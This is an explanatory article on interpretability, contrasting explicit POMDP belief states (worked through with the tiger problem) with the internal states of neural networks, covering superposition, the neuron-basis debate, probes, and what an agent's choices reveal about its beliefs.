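# Interpreting the internal states and decisions of large neural networks, compared with explicit beliefs

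## What is a belief state, and how does it explain an action?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. When a network steers a robot, buys a product on a website or edits a company's code, people may want to know why it took that action. People usually explain each other's actions by mentioning beliefs. For example, she took an umbrella because she thought it would rain. Some artificial agents' actions can be explained the same way, because their designers gave them a labelled store of beliefs and a rule for acting on it. A large neural network has no such store. It computes with long lists of numbers, and nothing in its design marks any of them as a belief.

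Agents with labelled beliefs are simpler and older, and they are the natural place to start because we can write down a complete explanation of an agent's action and check it by hand.

### Acting without seeing the whole world

The standard model of an agent with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) introduce it in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* using the example of a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but its movements sometimes fail and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. After a while it may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but not yet be able to tell which.

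A POMDP consists of:

- a set of world states, where a world state s is the true condition of the environment, which the agent may not observe directly;
- a set of actions a;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate payoff of action a in state s;
- a set of observations o, with an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

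Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next world state depends only on the current state and the action.

A belief state b is a probability distribution over world states, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. It assigns each state s a probability b(s), and these probabilities add up to 1. After each action and observation the agent computes a new belief b′ from the old one:

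b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The agent applies Bayes' theorem at each step to update its belief. The sum on the right predicts the probability of s′ by adding up the chances of reaching it from every possible previous state, each weighted by the old belief in that state. Multiplying by O(o | s′, a) then gives more weight to states that make the actual observation likely and less to the others. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent divides all the results by their total to make them add up to 1.

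Kaelbling and her co-authors give an example with four squares in a row and a goal in the third. The other three squares look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and an agent that hits the end of the row stays put. Suppose the agent starts out equally unsure between squares 1, 2 and 4, moves east, and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. Not seeing the goal rules out the third square, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, its probability of being in the fourth square rises to 0.74.

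The belief is far smaller than the history, the full sequence of actions and observations, but it keeps everything that matters for the decision, so statisticians call it a sufficient statistic. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) states that knowing the belief gives a decision-maker as much information as the complete history. This is true because, under the Markov property, future states and rewards depend on the past only through the present world state. The past is therefore useful only as evidence about that state, and the belief already contains all of that evidence. An optimal policy (the rule that maps an agent's history or belief to an action) can therefore take the belief as its only input.

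The result holds only if the agent computes the belief correctly, which requires knowing T and O, as *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2018) stresses. In most realistic problems, the agent isn't given those functions. An agent with a wrong model will still act on its belief, but the belief won't match the true probabilities.

### The tiger problem

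The best-known worked example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has only two world states. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door scores +10, and opening the tiger's door scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening either door resets the game, with the tiger placed at random.

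Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.50. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction matters. After one sound from the left,

b = (0.85 × 0.50) / (0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 0.85

and after a second,

b = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

Suppose first that the agent has one step left. Opening the right-hand door gives a reward of 10 with probability b and −100 with probability 1 − b, so its expected value is 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100. Listening gives a reward of −1 whatever the belief.

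| Sounds heard | Belief "tiger on left" | Open right door | Open left door | Listen | Best single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 | −45 | −1 | listen |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 | −83.5 | −1 | listen |
| left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 | −96.7 | −1 | open right door |

The second row shows why the agent needs the whole distribution, not just its best guess. After one sound the tiger is probably on the left, and an agent that acted only on the most likely world state would open the right-hand door, at an expected loss of 6.5. The agent switches from listening to opening when 110b − 100 exceeds −1, which happens when its belief b exceeds 0.90.

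The example also illustrates sufficiency. A sound from the left multiplies the odds by a fixed factor and a sound from the right divides them by the same factor, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The sequence left, right, left, left leads to the same 0.97 as left, left. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten sounds, but they lead to only eleven different beliefs.

With more than one step left, the agent must also count what an action does for later decisions. The value of a belief is then

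V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where P(o | b, a) is the probability of observing o after action a, and b′ is the belief that would follow. The first sum is the immediate expected reward and the second is the expected value of continuing from the new belief.

The future term can reverse a choice. Take the belief of 0.97 again, but with two steps left and no discounting. If the agent opens the right-hand door now, its expected reward is 6.7. The game then resets, and its best last step is to listen, for a reward of −1 and an expected total of 5.7. If it listens first, it gets −1, and with probability 0.83 it hears the left side again, reaches a belief above 0.99 and opens the door for an expected 9.4. Otherwise its belief falls to 0.85 and it listens once more. The expected total is about 6.6, so the agent should listen first. Kaelbling and colleagues found that with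 two or three steps left, the best first move is to listen at every belief, while with four or more, opening a door is again best at some beliefs. *Convex Is Back* (2025), a paper on solving such problems with deep learning, gives the general solution: listen until the belief passes a threshold. The immediate rewards alone determine that threshold only when one step is left.

### What the explanation consists of

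Suppose the agent has heard the tiger twice on the left, has one step left, and opens the right-hand door. A full answer to "why?" has four parts:

1. A belief: it put probability 0.97 on the tiger being on the left.
2. A set of values: at that belief, opening the right-hand door was worth 6.7, listening −1, and opening the left-hand door −96.7.
3. A comparison: 6.7 was the largest.
4. A counterfactual: with one sound fewer it would have listened, because its belief would have been 0.85 and opening would have been worth −6.5.

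This explanation is more than a plausible story because the program used these numbers to choose. Anyone can change the belief or any other number and rerun the calculation. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 20 instead of 100, opening the door after a single sound would be worth 5.5, and the agent would have opened it then. So the explanation can separate what the agent believed from what it stood to gain or lose, which the action alone does not do. When the agent plans further ahead, the values change and become harder to check by hand, because each one summarises a tree of possible continuations, but the four parts stay the same.

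Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, describe earlier systems that explain behaviour through a POMDP's beliefs, rewards, transitions and observations, and add a way for the user to ask "why not this instead?" In their simulation, a robot searches a grid for a missing person. Finding the person is worth 500, and visiting a cell that the user has marked is worth 3. After the search, the user knows where the person was and proposes a route through the marked cell and then straight to the target. In that run, the user's route would have earned 334, against the robot's 270. But the robot did not know the location. Averaged over its initial belief, which spread the probability evenly over the grid, the robot's policy scored 0.73 on finding the person, a discounted measure of how often it succeeds, and the user's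 route scored 0.30. The robot's choice was good given its belief, but an explanation based only on the true world state would wrongly make it look poor.

All of this depends on an explicit belief, which is a belief state stored as a labelled object that the designers defined and anyone can read. POMDP planners keep one, and so do agents that use active inference, a framework from neuroscience.

### Agents that go straight from history to action

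An agent can act well without storing a belief. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the long-run solution to the tiger problem reduces to a small diagram of nodes and arrows, called a "plan graph". An agent following it keeps listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and only has to remember which node it is at. If listening is 65% accurate, the required lead grows to five and the graph needs more nodes. The graph contains no probabilities, but anyone who knows how the planner derived it can still label each node with the beliefs it represents.

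A trained neural network comes with no such derivation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environments for language-model agents, defines the policy as a function that maps the whole history to a probability for each action and is stored in the model's internal parameters, the numbers set during training. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) calls this a history-conditioned policy with no explicit belief. It points out that two histories that justify exactly the same belief can still lead such an agent to different actions because their text differs in order or formatting, and nothing in the architecture prevents this.

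There is a middle stage between history and action, and it is where interpretability research looks. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, describe a language-model agent as a chain: the history produces an internal state at each layer of the network, and these internal states produce the policy. An internal state is simply the numbers a network carries while it computes. For networks that process a history step by step, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, set the two kinds of update next to each other, with o′ for the new observation:

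b′ = f(b; a, o′)

h′ = u(h; a, o′)

Both f and u take the old state, the last action and the new observation, and return a new state. But f follows from the known functions T and O, while u is learned in training. Each entry of b has a name, such as "tiger on the left", but the entries of h do not. The literature uses "hidden state" both for s, the condition of the world, and for h, the numbers in the network. Calling s the "world state" and h the "internal state" avoids this ambiguity.

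The two rules are similar enough that a network could have an implicit belief, which is information equivalent to a belief state, encoded in the network's numbers without labels. But the similarity does not guarantee one. Igl and colleagues expected recurrent networks to rely on remembered features and simple heuristics. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), Kuo, Dabney and colleagues trained recurrent networks that played easier versions of the tiger game almost optimally, although their internal states did not match the belief state.

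Five terms cover most of what researchers do with internal states:

- An activation is the vector of numbers at one point in a network for one input.
- A recurrent hidden state, the h above, is the vector that a recurrent network carries from one time step to the next.
- The residual stream is the vector at each text position of a transformer, the design behind most language models, that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector leaving a layer is the vector that entered it plus the outputs of the layer's two blocks, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets out.
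- A probe is a small separate model, often a linear or logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from activations.
- Steering means changing a network's behaviour by altering its activations during a run, typically by adding a vector to them, while the parameters stay fixed.

A programmer can test the counterfactual on the tiger agent by replacing 0.97 with 0.85, after which the agent listens. Steering is the nearest equivalent for a network, but the programmer must first find out which of the network's numbers, if any, represent the belief.

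## Why is the state of a deep network hard to read?

Even a very small network can be hard to read. Suppose a network playing the tiger game holds two numbers: its belief that the tiger is on the left, 0.97, and the number of steps remaining, 1. The next layer computes the value of opening the right-hand door by multiplying the first number by 110 and the second by 0, then subtracting 100, which gives 6.7.

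A second network carries the sum and the difference of those two numbers instead, 1.97 and −0.03. Its next layer multiplies both by 55, adds the results and subtracts 100, which also gives 6.7. The two networks give the same output for every input, but neither number in the second network is a belief.

### Free coordinates

The sum-and-difference trick is one case of a general rule. Let h be the internal state, W the weights that read it, and R any invertible matrix. If we replace h by Rh and W by WR⁻¹, then

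(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh

and the network's behaviour stays the same, provided that the layers that produce h also multiply their output by R. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Both versions have the same outputs, so a network's good performance is no evidence that it uses the readable version.

This freedom applies to the residual stream of a transformer, because every layer reads from it and adds to it through matrices. Most transformers also divide the vector by a measure of its length before each block reads it, so R has to preserve length, which limits it to rotations and reflections. That still leaves infinitely many choices, so a single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions or other structures in activation space that each correspond to one property of the input or the computation. In the second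 network above, the belief is the direction in which both numbers increase equally.

A direction doesn't always have one fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task, but together steer towards an unrelated one. These vectors were optimised to behave this way, so features that arise in ordinary training may have more consistent effects. But a researcher who has tested a direction at one strength can't assume that it will have the same kind of effect at another.

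Individual neurons are a partial exception to the freedom to choose coordinates. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between text positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix, then applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" for the unit that computes one of these numbers, and measure its activation after the non-linear function. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

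The non-linear function ties the computation to particular coordinates. The simplest one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons of a network therefore changes what it computes. This makes a neuron a real unit of the computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the unit corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

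### Superposition

A network may need to represent more features than it has dimensions. It can still store them if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives the standard mathematical account, based on small ReLU networks.

Take three features and only two dimensions, and give the features directions of length 1 at 120° to each other:

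f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the internal state is h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃. To read a feature, the network takes the inner product of h with that feature's direction. Two different directions here have an inner product of cos 120° = −0.5, so the reading for the first feature is

x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

The last two terms are interference from the other features.

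| Strengths of the three features | Readings | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two dimensions can represent three features when only one is active, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active at full strength, both read at half strength. If one of the two is weaker, it can disappear, and when all three are equally active, the state is the same as when none is.

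Superposition suits features that are rarely active, because they seldom occur together. If each of three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.03% of inputs. If each is active on 30% of inputs, the figure is about 22%. Superposition also suits large networks, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles, with little interference between any two.

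A belief over three world states is a special case because its probabilities add up to 1, so two numbers are enough to store it. After one move, the agent in the row of four squares gave squares 1, 2 and 4 probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Stored in the 120° layout, this belief produces readings of −0.35, 0.175 and 0.175, and the formula (reading + 0.5) / 1.5 recovers the probabilities exactly. But a researcher has to know the layout to choose this formula. One who expected three separate features and applied a ReLU, which sets negative readings to zero, would wrongly conclude that the agent had ruled out square 1.

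Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how closely their small networks resemble real ones, but superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field stopped studying neurons directly and began training additional networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the overlapping features.

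### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had helped find the original evidence for superposition. In a group of connected neurons in InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

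Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the retrained version 99–100% were. Cammarata then varied the network's size by a factor of 300. If superposition made neurons hard to interpret, smaller networks should mix more unrelated things in each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

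For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes.

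Tigges and colleagues followed with a technical paper on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied on each run, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were polysemantic, with several important roles. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and using only that description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

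*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines how neurons affect a model's output, whereas earlier work mostly examined what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the Gospels. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

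Critics doubted that legible neurons would explain much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agrees that the work is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

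The technical paper weakens the charge that the essay was only a hunch, but it strengthens the objection about scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same test to 23 open models, keeping only as many of the strongest neurons as each model needed to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of these neurons had a clear label, a person could not use a list of 286,000 labels as an explanation, and someone would still have to show how the neurons combine.

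It is also unclear whether the labels help in unfamiliar situations. Telling a neuron's preferred text from random text is a fairly easy test, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes harder ones. One is to invent a random partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), give the model a list of observations from it, and ask for the next observation. To do well, the model would have to track a world state it had never met in training, and labels based on ordinary text might not reveal how it did so.

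Both sides may be partly right, because they are often talking about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs it much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is correct, legible neurons would not make the residual stream legible, and any belief that passes from one layer to the next has to travel through that stream.

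### A state in many places

A recurrent network passes everything it retains from the past through one vector, while a transformer has a separate residual-stream vector for every token at every layer. Its attention blocks can also fetch information from any earlier token. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 86 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

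Suppose a transformer reads a record of the tiger game: left, right, left, left. It could update a belief after every sound, or it could leave each sound at its own position and work out the balance only when it has to choose. In the second case, no vector contains a belief until the last position, and perhaps only in the later layers there. A researcher who examines the third position might find a belief of 0.85, which was correct at that point but is out of date after the fourth sound, or only the word "left".

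Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, shows one way to account for all the positions at once. Golden holds the non-linear parts of the computation at the values they take for one particular text. The model's final vector y is then a sum with one term for each token:

y = Σᵢ Jᵢ(x) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input vector for token i, and Jᵢ(x) is a matrix calculated from the whole text x. The sum reproduces the model's output with an error of about one part in a million. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the sum gives the exact contribution of each token to the output.

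Every matrix depends on the whole text, so changing one word means recalculating all of them. Golden notes that the old matrices are not accurate even for inputs very close to the original. The formula divides up the credit for one output, but it can't be used to predict what the model would output for a different text, so it does not supply the counterfactual that comes with an explicit belief.

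Information spread across many neurons can still be readable. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. When they moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers may therefore not need to interpret each layer differently, but they still have to find the neurons that together represent a belief.

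### Belief and value combined

An agent with explicit beliefs stores what is likely and what is valuable in separate, labelled parts of its model. In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) see this labelling as the main advantage of such agents, because anyone can read each factor's contribution from the structure of the model. A policy network is trained to choose good actions, so it needs to keep only the information that affects those actions and has no comparable reason to separate belief from value.

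The tiger game shows how the two can merge. With one step left and a penalty of L for meeting the tiger, opening the right-hand door is worth

10b − L(1 − b)

A belief of 0.97 with a penalty of 100 gives a value of 6.7, and so does a belief of 0.85 with a penalty of 12. A network that plays the game with different penalties can act correctly in both cases by computing this value and comparing it with −1, the value of listening. If its later layers carry only the 6.7, nobody can tell from them whether the agent was almost certain or faced only a small penalty.

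If the penalty never changes, the value is always 110b − 100, which is the belief on another scale. A probe could then predict the belief perfectly from a network that represented only the value, and its accuracy would not show which one the network represented. To separate the two, a researcher has to vary the rewards while the evidence stays the same, or vice versa.

The network may also discard detail. In the one-step game, the choice depends only on whether b is above 0.90 (or, for the other door, below 0.10), so beliefs of 0.97 and 0.99 can share one internal state. Lambrechts and colleagues found that recurrent networks lose beliefs about parts of the world irrelevant to their task. Training on text prediction probably causes less merging than training on reward, because predicting many different continuations requires keeping more information about the situation.

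### Information that the network does not use

Finding a belief in a network's activations does not show that the belief influenced the action. Suppose a network that plays the tiger game stores two numbers: the difference between how many sounds came from the left and how many from the right, and a record of whether the first sound came from the left. If the output weights on the second number are zero, that number can't affect any action, but a probe would still identify the first sound perfectly.

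Traces of the input are common in a network's internal states because early layers start from the input and later layers carry much of it forward. Even untrained networks do this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to a growing number of results in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper compares these results to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it had not corrected for the number of regions it tested. The paper recommends testing each explanation against a specific alternative. For a belief, one alternative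 is that the probe did the calculation itself, using traces of the input.

Connections between features can mislead in the same way. In the 120° layout, each feature affects the readings of the other two by −0.5 only because they share two dimensions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies the equivalent in a trained one-layer transformer. It defines interference weights as connections through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two features that never occur together can have a large connection. Anthropic's researchers had earlier noticed that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. Someone who read only the weights could therefore describe a route from belief to action that the model never uses.

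### What is left of the explanation

The explanation of the tiger agent's choice consisted of a belief, a set of values, a comparison and a counterfactual. With free coordinates, no label identifies the belief. Superposition makes the belief harder to read exactly, and harder to change without changing something else. Because the state is spread across many layers and positions, there may be no single place where a programmer can replace 0.97 with 0.85 to test the counterfactual. When belief and value merge, we can no longer separate what the agent thought likely from what it stood to gain or lose. Networks also carry information they do not use, so a belief found in one may not be what caused the action. The comparison is the easiest part to recover, because a policy network's last layer still produces a score for each action, and anyone can see which score was highest.

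## What do an agent's choices alone reveal about its beliefs?

Someone who cannot find a belief in a network's activations can still try to infer it from the network's choices. This works even when a company keeps the model's parameters private.

The difficulty is that an action, like the later layers of a network, can combine belief and value. In the tiger game with one step left, an agent with a belief of 0.97 and a penalty of 100 opens the right-hand door, and so does one with a belief of 0.85 and a penalty of 50. In general, an agent facing a penalty of L prefers opening that door to listening when

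b > (L − 1) / (L + 10)

One action therefore gives the observer one inequality with two unknowns, the agent's belief and the penalty. An observer who doesn't know the penalty can learn very little from the open door, because with a penalty of 8 the agent would open a door without having heard anything.

In an example from *Ramsey and Savage*, a chapter of a decision theory textbook, a roommate turns down a bet on Duke to win and takes a bet on a die that pays $5 more. The roommate may doubt that Duke will win, or may be almost certain of it but badly need the extra $5. We can often guess what people want, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are frequently unsure about both the goals and the beliefs of AI systems. As a result, many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour.

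An observer who controls the penalty can learn much more about the agent's belief by raising the penalty step by step until the agent stops opening the door. An agent with a belief of 0.85 stops at a penalty of about 63, and one with a belief of 0.97 stops at about 355. The observer can work out the belief from this switching point, as long as the agent cares about the penalty exactly as much as the observer assumes.

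### Measuring belief and value together

The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to drop that last assumption. His method uses an event that the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. One gamble gives the agent prize X if the coin lands heads and prize Y if it lands tails, and a second gamble swaps the prizes. If the agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the gambles, its degree of belief in heads must be 0.5, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explains.

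The coin can then measure values. If the agent is indifferent between a prize Z and a coin toss between X and Y, then Z is worth exactly halfway between them. Repeating this produces a scale of values, and the scale in turn measures any other belief. Suppose the scale puts the reward at 10 and the tiger at −100, and the agent is indifferent between opening the right-hand door and a certain loss of 6.5. Then

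b = (−6.5 + 100) / (10 + 100) = 0.85

Leonard Savage turned this idea into a complete theory in 1954. His representation theorem applies to an agent that has preferences between all possible acts, provided those preferences meet several coherence conditions. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Such an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The theorem requires a very rich set of preferences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* notes that it even requires infinitely many world states, although there are similar results for finite sets.

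The probabilities are unique only if we assume that the agent multiplies them by utilities and adds the results. Suppose another agent stores c = 9p + 1 instead of each probability p, and subtracts 1 and divides by 9 whenever it evaluates an act. It makes the same choices as Savage's agent, but the numbers it stores are not probabilities. This is the problem of free coordinates again, and observing more behaviour cannot solve it.

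Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems cannot establish what degrees of belief are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that the derived probabilities may differ from the agent's actual beliefs, but suggest that expected utility is still the best explanation of the agent's preferences. The two agents above are interchangeable for predicting more choices of the same kind, but the difference between them matters to a researcher who wants to find the belief inside the network and change it.

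### Same choices so far, different choices next

Even an observer who knows an agent's values and has seen all its choices in one environment may be unable to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. It has correctly learned that 40% of patients do well on A and 60% on B, so it prescribes B. It is then used for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the earlier patients had.

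Two internal models fit everything the AI has seen. The first predicts that 80% of the new patients would do well on B and 20% on A. The second predicts 40% on B and 80% on A. Their predictions differ for patients whose blood pressure the drug changes, and the earlier data contain no such patients. An AI with the first model would keep prescribing B, while one with the second would switch to A.

Bellot and colleagues calculate how far past behaviour narrows the possibilities. In this case, the AI might expect B to do anything from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. The range widens if the AI has learned to pursue a stand-in for the patient's health. If it counts at least 90% of the good outcomes as successes, and nobody knows how it counts the rest, the range runs from 64 points worse to 82 points better. With no known link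 between the stand-in and the measured outcome, past behaviour gives no information about the new choice. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range.

### What a competent agent has to know

Ramsey, Savage, and Bellot and colleagues all assume that the agent has beliefs, or acts as if it did. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume only that the agent is good at reaching goals. They give the agent its goals, which removes the uncertainty about what it wants, and prove that an agent must have a world model to succeed at enough of them.

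The term "world model" is still loosely defined, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes. Richens and colleagues use it for an estimate of the transition probabilities, which are the function T of a POMDP. Write P for one of them: the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

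- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the current state, and always chooses the same action when it has the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each to be met now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
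- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is the agent's failure rate.

With δ = 0.1, for example, an agent must have at least a 72% chance of reaching a goal that the best possible agent would reach 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

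|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error in the estimate of P is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Depth matters more than the failure rate. In the worst case, an agent with δ = 0.9 does only a tenth as well as possible, but at depth 1,001 its choices still determine P to within 0.065.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is 0.015, larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the standard and still be badly wrong about an accident that happens once in a hundred attempts.

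### Extracting a probability

The proof includes a procedure for extracting each probability from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot arm manages to pick up a block with probability 0.7 and can always go back to try again. An observer gives it a goal that it can reach in two ways:

1. Press the green button, then make ten attempts and succeed at most k times.
2. Press the red button, then make ten attempts and succeed more than k times.

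The robot can't affect whether an attempt succeeds, so its only decision is which button to press. A good agent presses the button for the more likely result. The observer repeats the question with larger and larger k and records only the first action each time, so the robot never has to make the ten attempts.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
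| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

An optimal agent switches from red to green at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. The exact match is partly luck, since the agent would switch at the same point for any P between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts give a more precise estimate. Each attempt adds two subgoals and the button adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, and 50 attempts make one of depth 101.

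An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate, δ, limits how far off it can be. At k = 6, green has only 54% of red's chance of success, so an agent with δ = 0.1 can't choose green. At k = 7, red has only 62% of green's chance, so the same agent can't choose red. It must therefore also switch at 7, while an agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

Savage's method finds the probabilities that best fit the agent's preferences, and these may be false. Richens and colleagues point out that it could assign a world model even to a policy that acts at random. Their own procedure finds the true probabilities, because an agent that was wrong about them would fail at some of the goals. They add that the procedure would recover the agent's own, possibly mistaken, model if the agent were nearly optimal by that model's standards. But this assumes that the agent has a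 model and acts on it, which their theorem was supposed to establish.

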